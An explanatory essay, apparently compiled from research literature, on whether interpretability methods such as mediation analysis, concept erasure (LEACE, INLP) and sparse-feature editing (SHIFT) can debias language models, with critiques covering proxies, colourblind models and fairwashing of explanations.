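# Interpretability and algorithmic fairness: can understanding a model's mechanism enable debiasing?

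## What bias, fairness and interpretability mean here

Algorithmic fairness research studies how automated decisions treat people from different social groups. Interpretability research studies how a model gets from its input to its output. Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen résumés, and the model recommends interviews for one group more often than for another, although the applicants are equally qualified. If an engineer can inspect the numbers the model computes on the way to each answer, can the engineer use them to make the decisions fair?

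In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose screening software virtually all Fortune 500 companies use, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

Bias here means a difference in a model's outputs that tracks a social group and is irrelevant to the task. For example, a hiring model would be biased if it rated nurses with the same licence differently because their surnames suggested different ethnic groups. Debiasing means changing the model, its inputs or its training so that a measured bias shrinks. The definition specifies a measured bias because standard measures of fairness can give conflicting results for the same model.

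### Ways to judge a decision fair

Group fairness compares rates between groups. In its simplest form, demographic parity, the rate of favourable decisions has to be equal:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a′)

Here Ŷ is the model's decision, A is the sensitive attribute (a social category such as race or sex), and the bar means "among people for whom". A model that invites 30 of every 100 men must invite 30 of every 100 women. Other definitions of fairness also use the true outcome for each person. Under equalised odds, applicants who would do the job well have the same chance of an invitation in every group, and the same is true of applicants who would do it badly. Under calibration, applicants the model marks as good turn out to be good equally often in every group. Loftus, Russell and colleagues explain in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that equalised odds and calibration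 cannot both hold except in special cases, such as perfect prediction. This conflict was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a score that estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that the score violated equalised odds, and its maker replied that it was calibrated.

Individual fairness requires that similar people get similar decisions, so it depends on how similarity is measured. For example, someone has to decide whether two applicants with the same grades from different colleges count as similar. Many facts about a person vary with race or sex, and Loftus and colleagues doubt that anyone can easily find a measure that doesn't reintroduce discrimination.

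The counterfactual test changes only the group on a single application and checks whether the decision changes. Counterfactual fairness, the criterion Loftus and colleagues favour, is a formal version of this test. American employment law has a similar one. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, quote a 2020 Supreme Court decision that directs courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". A model can satisfy group fairness and still fail this test for every person. Loftus and colleagues construct a case in which half of all people would get a yes only as members of one group, and the other half only as members of the other. The two groups receive a yes at equal rates, but changing any person's group would reverse their decision.

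### The audit study

Because the same person cannot apply for a job as a member of two races, an audit study sends out matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership. The most famous is Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). Between July 2001 and May 2002, they sent close to 5,000 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. An employer typically received two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly assigned one résumé a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a distinctively White name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates and dropped those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that people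 in public places in Chicago did not associate with the expected race. They then counted the employers' phone calls and e-mails.

Résumés with white-sounding names had a callback rate of 9.65 percent, about 50 percent higher than the 6.45 percent rate for those with African-American-sounding names. Because the names were assigned at random, the résumés were otherwise alike on average, so only the name can explain the gap. A better résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5 to 10.8 percent for white-sounding names, but only from 6.2 to 6.7 percent for African-American-sounding names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

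It is less certain exactly what the employers reacted to, because a name signals race but might also signal class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little relationship between callbacks and the education of mothers who chose each name, which counts against the class explanation. However, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which names also conveyed education, income and citizenship. Callbacks also don't show who would have been hired or what they would have been paid.

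The design carries over easily to language models, since an auditor can show a model the same résumé under two names. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models this way, each on 24,024 pairs of applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Nine of the thirteen later models favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, though two of those nine results are statistically weak. The other four showed no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women over men.

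Keita and colleagues got a different result when they asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male version of a résumé a higher average estimate, by roughly 1 to 3 percent. But the versions differed in wording as well as name, with adjectives such as "decisive" in the male versions and "empathetic" in the female ones. When the researchers separated these cues, the wording accounted for a good part of the gap. These audits make it hard to speak of a single bias in language models, because its direction depends on the model and on the decision. Anyone who reports having debiased a model therefore has to specify which gap has shrunk.

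### Looking inside the model

An audit examines a model's inputs and outputs but not what happens between them. Inside, the model is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. An activation is the list at one layer for one piece of input, which in a language model is roughly a word. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the idea.

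A list of three numbers is also a point in three-dimensional space, so activations can differ along a direction. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes the standard way to find the direction for a concept, which is to run the model on inputs from two groups, average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the average is (7, 1, 0) for applications from men and (5, 1, 0) for applications from women. The difference is (2, 0, 0), so the direction for sex runs along the first axis. In a real model, the direction would normally combine a great many entries. Some concepts need several dimensions, so researchers look for a subspace, such as a plane.

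Whether a given concept has a direction is an empirical question. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) find good support for the view that some concepts have one. The stronger view, that all concepts do, is false for some models.

Subtracting averages works only for a concept the researcher already has in mind. Reading single entries doesn't help much either, because one entry tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has entries, which is possible as long as few are active at once. Researchers try to separate these concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second, small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature. A person or another language model then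 labels each feature, for example as "female first names", by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Such labels can be unreliable. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which people gave very different meanings to the same directions depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Sparse autoencoders also lose some of the information in the activations they rewrite. When researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the model with the output of a 16-million-feature autoencoder, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore treats features as candidate explanations that need a causal test.

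The causal test is to change the activation and see what happens to the output. In the example above, ablation removes the component along the direction for sex, so an activation of (6.8, 3, 1) becomes (0, 3, 1). Steering adds or subtracts some amount of the direction while the model runs; adding two units to the original activation gives (8.8, 3, 1). Men and women both average well above zero on this component, so zero is not a neutral value. Karvonen and Marks found that setting the component to zero could leave some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give a valid answer. They preferred to move it to the midpoint between the two group averages, which gives (6, 3, 1) in the example.

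Without a test of this kind, a researcher can easily be misled. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on activations, may predict an applicant's sex very accurately from some layer even though nothing later in the network uses that information. Sharkey and colleagues stress that probes detect correlations. If ablating a component changes the decision, that is at least some evidence that the component played a part in it.

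### Total, direct and indirect effects

Ablation is an example of an intervention, a concept that fairness researchers also use. Interventions are defined on a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its causes and from background factors that the model doesn't explain. Intervening on a variable V, written do(V = v), means replacing V's equation with the value v and computing the other variables from their usual equations.

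Take a screening model that scores applicants by the rule

S = 2E + C + G

where E is years of experience, G is the applicant's group (0 or 1), and C is 1 if the applicant attended a certain college and 0 otherwise. In this invented world everyone in group 1 went to that college and nobody in group 0 did, because group membership decides who goes there: C = G. For an applicant with three years of experience the scores come out as follows.

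| Situation | G | C | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant is in group 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Change the group, keep the college as it was | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Change the group, let the college follow | 1 | 1 | 8 |

Changing G from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 8 − 6 = 2. The direct effect, with college held fixed, is 7 − 6 = 1. The indirect effect, which runs through college, is 8 − 7 = 1. An auditor who changes the group signal but not the college line would measure only the direct effect, half of the total. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) defines the same quantities for real résumé-scoring models, as averages over many applicants.

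Any of these numbers can differ from the gap in the raw data. Suppose that applicants in group 1 also have, on average, one more year of experience, because both group and experience depend on where people live. The average scores of the two groups then differ by 4, of which 2 comes from the extra year. An intervention on G still shifts the score by 2. The notation do(G = 1) assumes modularity, meaning that one can change G without changing the other equations. Whether this is possible for race and sex is disputed.

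The arithmetic doesn't determine whether the path through college is unfair. Yu and colleagues follow American legal doctrine, which lets an employer defend a disparity that arises through job-related qualifications but not one that arises through proxies for race, such as a name or an address. They count level of education as a qualification. Karvonen and Marks, by contrast, added college affiliations to résumés as a cue to race, comparing historically Black institutions such as Howard with Georgetown and Emory, and treated the resulting gap in interview rates as a bias to remove. Level of education and the particular college attended are different facts, but a single line on a résumé usually contains both.

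Graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973 raise the same difficulty. The university admitted 44.3 percent of the men who applied and 34.6 percent of the women, yet each department admitted men and women at about the same rate. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to more selective departments. Loftus and colleagues note that one can still call the result unfair if the women's choice of department was shaped by how society brings up girls.

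Direct and indirect effects can also cancel out. If the rule were S = 2E + C − G, being in group 1 would lower the score by one point directly and raise it by one point through college, so the total effect of group would be zero. An auditor who looked only at the overall gap would pass such a model. Yu and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in 6 of 120 tests on screening models.

### What understanding might be good for

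Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, separate several claims that people often conflate. Understanding a model might reveal a bias, show where it comes from, or help someone remove it. With the original scoring rule, an auditor can detect the bias from the scores alone, but finding its source requires knowing that one point comes from G and one through C.

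Removal is harder than either. Deleting the G term leaves S = 2E + C, and group 1 is still a point ahead. Deleting C as well closes the gap but discards any information the college gives about the applicant's ability to do the job. Nobody has written out the terms for a language model as we have here, and the numbers that carry an applicant's sex into a hiring decision may be the same ones the model needs to get a pronoun right.

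The positions in this debate differ mostly over removal. Some interpretability researchers hold that finding the responsible computation is what makes a dependable correction possible. Their critics reply that people can correct a model without understanding it, and that a model can remain unfair even when people understand it well. Some philosophers object to an earlier step in the argument, the idea that race or sex is something one can set to a value, as the example does with G. Others think a causal model can accommodate that objection if it describes race at more than one level of detail.

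## The case that understanding a mechanism lets one correct it

Anyone who can read the scoring rule S = 2E + C + G can see which term adds a point for group membership, and can delete it. Some interpretability researchers hope to do the same with language models. Their argument needs four premises:

1. Particular computations inside the model produce the biased output, and researchers can find them.
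2. Engineers can change those computations without disturbing the rest of the model.
3. The model uses the same representation of a group in many contexts, so a change that works in one context will work in others.
4. Instructions and output filters do not carry over in this way. An instruction is more text for the model to process, and its effect may depend on the text around it. A filter catches only what its designers thought to look for.

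If the premises hold, a person who has found the mechanism can correct the model even in situations nobody has tested, whereas an audit covers only the résumés that someone has sent. Whether the premises hold is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models and between biases. The idea that engineers can change one computation without changing the others applies the modularity assumption to the parts of a network. The most direct evidence on instructions comes from Karvonen and Marks's résumé-screening experiments.

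The argument is vague about how much a person has to understand. It might be enough to know where in the model the bias arises, or one might have to know what each component represents. Researchers' methods differ a good deal on this.

Explanation and fairness became a joint research programme around 2020. That year NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, held a workshop called *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Interpretability*. Its organisers wrote that statistical measures of fairness had run into difficulties, that causal models might supply better definitions, and that interpretability could sometimes be "more actionable" than work on causality. They asked which interpretability tools are useful for "detecting bias and building fair systems", which suggests they thought the same tools might do both.

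### Finding the components that carry a bias

A probe can pick out information that a model never uses, so finding the computation responsible for a model's behavior takes an intervention. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics. It measures indirect effects, such as the effect a drug has because its side effects lead patients to take aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated the components of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as the intermediate step, which is the aspirin's role in the drug example.

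They gave the model prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of the next word being "he" or "she". For a profession stereotyped as female, their measure of bias was

y = P(he) / P(she)

and for one stereotyped as male they turned the ratio upside down. A model with no preference would score 1. In their worked example, "he" has a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y is about 0.14. When "man" replaces "nurse", the probabilities become 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and y rises to about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or roughly 92.6.

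To measure how much of this runs through one component z, they kept "nurse" in the prompt but set z to the value it takes when the prompt has "man" instead. The indirect effect of z is

average over prompts of [ y(original prompt, z from the altered prompt) / y(original prompt) − 1 ]

If copying over a single neuron's value (one entry of an activation) doubled the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, that neuron would have an indirect effect of 1.

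Vig and colleagues ran this experiment on 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. In the small version of GPT-2, copying over about 4 percent of the neurons had as much effect as copying over all of them. More than half of those neurons were in the first two layers, where the model has done little more than look up the words.

They also tested attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. They used longer prompts, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The first fits the stereotype because it makes "she" the nurse. Intervening on ten of small GPT-2's 144 heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all of them. The six most useful heads were in the fourth and fifth of twelve layers. One head in the fifth layer linked the pronoun directly to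 the person who fitted the stereotype. A copy of GPT-2 with random weights showed almost no gender effect, so the pattern comes from training.

This is good evidence that a bias can be located in particular parts of a model, but weaker evidence that engineers can treat those parts separately. When Vig and colleagues intervened on the neurons of small GPT-2 one at a time, the effects summed to 4.0. When they intervened on all the neurons together, the effect was 112.3. Most of the effect therefore comes from neurons acting in combination, and testing them singly would miss it. For attention heads, the summed effects were within about 11 percent of the joint effect. There is also some doubt about what the neurons encode, since replacing "nurse" with "man" changes the model's information about actual gender as well as the stereotype, two things that *GKnow* (2026) measures separately.

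Later researchers have found the bias in other places. *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Chintam and colleagues masked attention heads in GPT-2 and found the gender-biased ones mostly in the last four layers. It also cites several studies that found biased neurons mainly in the final layers, although in some models they appear at both ends of the network. In the literature that *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) reviews, probes detect social bias best in the middle layers, and detect it even when the outputs look unbiased. These studies used different bias tests and scoring methods, so each result may be correct for what was measured. But an engineer who wants to edit the source of a bias would get a different answer from each study about where to find it.

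Vig and colleagues did not try to remove the bias. They suggested that mediation analysis could show other people where and how to intervene.

### Erasing a concept from the representation

By then, researchers had been removing gender from representations for some years without asking which components used it. They started with word embeddings, which assign each word one list of numbers, whatever sentence it appears in. Words with similar meanings get similar lists, and differences between lists can capture relationships. For example, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) showed that in an embedding trained on Google News articles, "man" minus "woman" is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

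Their remedy has three steps. The first is to take ten pairs such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", subtract one word of each pair from the other, and find the direction g that accounts for most of the variation among the differences. The second, neutralising, applies to every word that ought to have no gender, such as "nurse". It removes the word's component along g and rescales the result to length 1:

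w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / ‖w − (w · g)g‖

The third step, equalising, adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word, such as "babysit", is equally far from both. The word "grandmother" keeps its female meaning.

A small invented example shows what this can leave behind. Let the gender direction be the first axis, and take three words:

| Word | Before | After neutralising |
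|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| captain | (−0.6, −0.64, 0.48) | (0, −0.8, 0.6) |

The words no longer have a gender component, but "nurse" is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain", so anyone who knew the stereotype for "receptionist" could guess the one for "nurse". Bolukbasi and colleagues called such associations between neutral words indirect bias.

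In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) measured how much gender association remains after debiasing. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender associations in the original embedding, 500 for each gender, and had an algorithm sort the neutralised versions into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original associations 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg then trained a classifier on 1,000 neutralised words and tested it on 4,000 others, where it recovered the original association with 88.9 percent accuracy. Another team had tried to confine gender to a single entry in each word's vector during training so that users could drop it, but the classifier reached 96.5 percent accuracy on that embedding.

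Gonen and Goldberg thought the gender direction measures a word's association with gender but does not determine it. They considered the associations left after removing that direction to be the dangerous ones. A résumé classifier trained on past hiring decisions could still learn to prefer words associated with men, even if none of those words had a component along the gender direction.

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded by letting an algorithm find the directions. They train a linear classifier to predict gender from a weighted sum of each vector's entries. They delete the direction it uses, train a new classifier on what is left, and repeat until no linear classifier can predict gender better than chance. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy on strongly gendered words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent. The type of classifier that Gonen and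 Goldberg had used also dropped to chance. However, a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0 percent of the time.

One of their comparisons is a problem for the view that the correction works because of understanding. Removing ten directions that the algorithm had found lowered linear accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten that people had chosen and could make sense of, from pairs like "she" and "he", lowered it only to 80.7 percent. The algorithm's directions were more effective, and nobody needed to interpret them.

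### When no linear predictor can succeed

Deleting dozens of directions can damage other information. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single well-aimed projection protected gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds did, and disturbed the rest of the embedding less. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, supplied the theory. They proved that no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average:

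E[X | Z = z] = E[X] for every group z

Here X is the activation and Z is the group. A linear predictor's average output for a group depends only on the group's average input, so groups with the same average input get the same average output. Belrose and colleagues show that if all groups have the same average input, the predictor's expected error is no lower than that of a constant guess. Some linear predictor can do better if the averages differ.

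LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the smallest edit of its kind that makes the averages equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[X])

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part correlated with the group, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For two groups, the edit removes at most one direction. In the earlier example, the averages were (7, 1, 0) for men and (5, 1, 0) for women. If there are as many men as women and the entries are uncorrelated, LEACE sets everyone's first entry to 6, the midpoint edit that Karvonen and Marks preferred to setting it to zero. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that the usual way of deleting a concept by steering is LEACE applied to standardised activations.

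LEACE prevents linear predictors from recovering gender, at least on data like those used to compute the averages. But Gonen and Goldberg recovered gender with a non-linear classifier, and equal averages don't prevent that. Suppose that along some direction half the men are at −1 and half at +1, while all the women are at 0. Both groups average zero, yet the rule "far from zero means a man" is always right. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, tried to remove this kind of information by using a neural network instead of a linear classifier to decide what to remove. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can block every non-linear predictor without harming the representation, unless they know in detail how the data arose.

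The linear guarantee also has a limitation that matters more directly for fairness, which is that a classifier retrained on the edited activations can regain bias. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to BERT and used the edited activations to predict people's professions from short online biographies. They measured bias as the difference in how often the classifier was right about women and men in the same profession. Combined across professions, this difference fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. But when they retrained the profession classifier on the edited activations, the difference rose to 0.158.

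This is probably partly because the guarantee covers men and women overall, while bias is measured within each profession. For example, an entry could be 2 for male nurses and female professors, and 0 for female nurses and male professors. With equal numbers in each group, men and women both average 1, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But among nurses, everyone's gender can be read from the entry. Ravfogel and colleagues noticed the problem in 2020 and trained each round's classifier within a single profession. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) also addresses it, by imposing the erasure condition separately within each class of the task.

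Belrose and colleagues tested whether linear erasure affects the behaviour of a language model, which is itself non-linear. They erased linear information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer in turn. For the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. The model evidently uses linear information about grammar. They did not test whether the same is true of a narrower concept, such as a stereotype about nurses.

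### A person decides which features are irrelevant

Concept erasure requires very little understanding of the model. The engineer supplies examples labelled by gender and the algorithm computes an edit, so nobody has to know how the model uses gender. The method fails when gender coincides with what the model is supposed to predict. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) sets up that situation.

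Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses only. Sorting these biographies by gender or by profession gives identical answers, so the classifier cannot learn from the labels which one is intended. LEACE would not help, because equalising the averages for men and women would also equalise those for professors and nurses. They then tested the classifier on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. It got the profession right 61.9 percent of the time, but its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 percent of the time, so it had mostly learned to sort by gender.

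Their correction procedure, SHIFT, starts with sparse autoencoders trained on the parts of Pythia-70M, the very small language model that supplied the classifier's input. They estimated each feature's indirect effect on the classifier's accuracy, as Vig and colleagues had done, but compared the feature's actual value with zero instead of with its value on another prompt. Calculating the effect exactly for so many features would have been too slow, so they approximated it from how steeply the output changes with each feature. Sixty-seven features had a sizeable effect.

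Marks and colleagues then inspected the 67 features. For each one, they looked at the texts that activated it most strongly and the words that became more or less likely when they removed it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They judged it irrelevant to the task. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they kept it. They rejected 55 features and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the final classifier on the original one-sided data.

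| Classifier | Profession accuracy (%) | Gender accuracy (%) | Accuracy for worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| 55 features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

On the balanced set, a gender accuracy of 50 percent means the classifier's answers carry no information about gender. The worst group is the one of the four with the lowest profession accuracy. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data.

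This is the clearest case in which the correction depended on human understanding. Someone had to know that "née" is about marriage and "RN" about a job to drop the first and keep the second, because the labels did not contain that information. As a check, Marks and colleagues instead removed the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender, which they identified using balanced data that the human readers had not used. Profession accuracy was again 88.5 percent, but accuracy for the worst group was lower than with the human selection, at 62.9 percent.

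Marks and colleagues also tried the same procedure on single neurons but gave up, because they could understand almost none of them and so could not decide which to remove. When they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons instead, profession accuracy reached only 75.5 percent.

The test was easy in some respects. The model was tiny, there were only two professions, and much of the gender information was in pronouns and first names, which are simple to recognise. A feature that responds to a neighbourhood or a college would be harder to judge, since it may relate to both race and qualifications. The autoencoders also missed between 1 and 15 percent of the variation in the activations, and a person reviewing the features cannot reject information that they don't capture.

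SHIFT provides little evidence about whether a correction made in one context holds in others, because the balanced test set contained the same two professions. The evidence that models reuse their components is mostly indirect. Vig and colleagues found that many of the same attention heads mattered across different versions of their data. Marks and colleagues found that Pythia-70M handles subject-verb agreement in much the same way whether a prepositional phrase or a relative clause separates the subject from the verb, with over 85 percent of the features in common. But the overlap was smaller for simpler sentences, and grammatical agreement is much more clearly defined than social bias.

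### Locating and editing in 2026

Finding a component and then changing it is now standard practice. In their survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) catalogue more than 200 papers that take this approach, with fairness as one of eight areas of application. They criticise earlier reviews for treating interpretability as an observational science, and want it used to improve models from the inside. Their scheme separates diagnosis, which identifies the components responsible for a behaviour, from intervention, which changes them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), another review, presents SHIFT as an example of moving from diagnosis to intervention.

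*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (August 2026) extends the pattern beyond models that write text, to search systems that rank documents by comparing their activations with those of the query. Earlier attempts to reduce gender bias in such systems retrained them with extra data or an altered objective, which can be expensive or make the rankings worse. The study looks for the components responsible for gender sensitivity so that later corrections can be narrower. It argues in part that changing a few components should be cheaper than retraining and do less harm to the rankings.

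*Fairness Pruning* (2026) extends this pattern to editing the model. It starts with pairs of prompts that differ only in one demographic attribute, like the résumés in an audit study. It selects candidate neurons for removal based on how differently each responds to the two prompts in a pair and how important it is to the model's structure. It then sets the chosen neurons to zero and tests the model on bias benchmarks and general ability.

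In SHIFT, a person had to interpret each feature and decide whether it was relevant to the task. *Fairness Pruning* replaces that judgement with a score and works on neurons, which Marks and colleagues found almost impossible to interpret. An engineer can follow every step without learning what any of the neurons represents, and can then judge the edit only by benchmark results, as with a retrained model.

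## The case that explaining a model does not make it fair

If an engineer ends up judging an edit by its benchmark results, sceptics think the explanation often contributes very little. An auditor can measure a gap between groups from a model's decisions alone, as Gao and colleagues did by comparing decisions on pairs of applicants. Understanding a rule also doesn't make it fair. The extra point for group 1 in S = 2E + C + G is easy to see, but applicants in group 0 still lose out. Unfairness also often comes from the data, the quantity the developers chose to predict, or the way people use the predictions, rather than from the model itself.

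People who hope to correct models by understanding them can accept most of this, including that a gap can be detected without an explanation and that a transparent rule can be unfair. But they expect to find the cause of the gap inside the model, and if the cause lies elsewhere, the model may be the wrong place to intervene.

### Seven claims about explanations

Deck and colleagues reviewed 175 articles on explainable AI and fairness, all from 2016 or later, and sorted their claims into seven types. Explainable AI is a broader field than the study of network internals. Two of its best-known tools, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a single decision, without needing access to the inside of the network. *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models* (Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues, 2022) describes how they work on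 text. LIME deletes various words, records how the model's output changes, and fits a simple linear rule to the results. SHAP divides the output among the words using a game theory formula for splitting a joint payoff among players.

Deck and colleagues distinguish between observing whether a model is fair and altering the model to make it fairer. Each of the seven claims has its own difficulty:

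| Claim | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| Explanations help to achieve fairness in general | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and the claim seldom specifies one |
| People can use explanations to report whether a model is fair | A low weight on a sensitive attribute does not show that groups get equal results |
| People can use them to find the source of unfairness | The answer depends on a prior definition of unfairness, and often on causal assumptions that may be false |
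| People can use them to reduce unfairness | Suppressing the attribute leaves other variables that carry the same information, and can make the unfairness worse |
| They help people judge whether a decision is fair | Whoever supplies the explanation can choose a misleading one |
| They make people feel fairly treated | People react mainly to whether the decision went their way, and may trust an unfair model |
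| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | People often rely on a model too much or too little even when they have an explanation |

The claim about reducing unfairness comes closest to what interpretability researchers hope for. Typically, a developer uses LIME to find that a model relies on sex, then retrains it without that variable. Other developers add a penalty during training for relying on it. Deck and colleagues object that these methods assume, usually without argument, that relying on the attribute is what makes a model unfair.

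### Why ignoring the attribute can fail

Suppose a lender approves every applicant from the north side of a city and nobody from the south side. 80 percent of applicants in group 0 live in the north, compared with 20 percent in group 1. The lender doesn't use group membership, so an accurate explanation of its rule would give group a weight of zero, but the approval rates are still 80 percent for group 0 and 20 percent for group 1. Neighbourhood is a proxy for group, which means it carries much of the same information as the sensitive attribute.

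Ignoring the attribute can also cause an error that using it would prevent. Deck and colleagues give the example of standardised tests, where people with money can pay for training and retake the exam. Suppose retaking it adds 10 points and only people in group 0 can afford to. A college that admits everyone with 70 points will take someone from group 0 who scored 62 at first and then retook the exam, but reject someone from group 1 who scored 68. If the college took group into account, it could correct for the 10 points, though the law sometimes forbids this. An engineer who made the admissions model blind to group would remove the only means of correcting the error.

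Balkır and colleagues suspect that the best explanation methods can currently produce is a "colourblind" model, which receives information about an attribute such as gender but ignores it. Most fairness measures assess only outcomes, whereas an explanation describes the process that led to them. Since nobody has a precise measure of a fair process, researchers usually settle for checking whether the model uses words tied to a group, such as gendered pronouns, and then aim for a colourblind model.

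The worry applies to some methods that work on a model's internals more than others. SHIFT produced a classifier that mostly ignored gender, which was the right result because gender has no bearing on whether a biography describes a nurse or a professor. LEACE also acts on proxies. In the lending example, it would give everyone the same value for neighbourhood, which would close the gap but also remove any information that neighbourhood provides about repayment. Neither method would help the college, which needs to use group membership rather than remove it.

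Balkır and colleagues also point out that tools like LIME explain one decision at a time, so users must already suspect a particular bias to know which decisions to examine. Even then, users may not recognise the bias. In their example, a hate-speech filter wrongly removes posts in which people reclaim a slur once used against them. An explanation would highlight the slur, and a user who didn't know about reclaimed slurs would think the removal was justified. SHIFT depends on the same kind of judgement.

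In 2022, Balkır and colleagues searched the main archive of language-processing papers and found only a handful that used explanation methods to investigate social bias. Almost all of these were about hate speech, and most explained just a few examples. The doubts of that period were therefore partly due to a lack of evidence.

### Explanations that mislead

Some of the best-known results in this debate are about deception. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, imagined a company facing a lawsuit from people its model had rejected. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees and is hard to read, and then searched for a short list of if-then rules that imitated the forest but looked fairer. The search minimised

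(1 − β) × error + β × unfairness + λ × K

Here the error is how often the rules disagree with the forest, the unfairness is the difference between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions, and K is the number of rules. Raising β gives more weight to looking fair and less to matching the forest, and λ penalises longer lists.

The forest had an unfairness of 0.13 when predicting from American census data who earned more than $50,000 a year. A rule list that agreed with it on 90.8 percent of people had an unfairness of 0.058. When Aïvodji and colleagues ran an auditing tool on both, sex was the second most important variable in the forest and the least important in the rule list. For each of 2,634 women the forest had rejected, they also found a rule list that gave the same rejection and showed no gap between men and women among similar people.

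The deception was weaker on records of criminal reoffending, where the chosen rules agreed with the forest only 74.8 percent of the time. An auditor who could compare the two would have found a mismatch for about one person in four. However, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) later found that misleading rules can carry over to new people and to other models, which makes them harder to detect.

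A company may not even need to build a substitute. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a bank that favours one demographic group. The bank could tell a rejected applicant that they would have got the loan if they belonged to another group, or it could mention only that they would have got it with twice the income.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* how to make these two explanation tools give misleading results. LIME and SHAP explain a model by testing it on altered inputs, many of which look unlike any real application. A dishonest developer can therefore build a model that detects which inputs look real, applies a discriminatory rule to those, and applies a harmless rule to the rest. The tools then describe mostly the harmless rule. Researchers have since looked for defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025).

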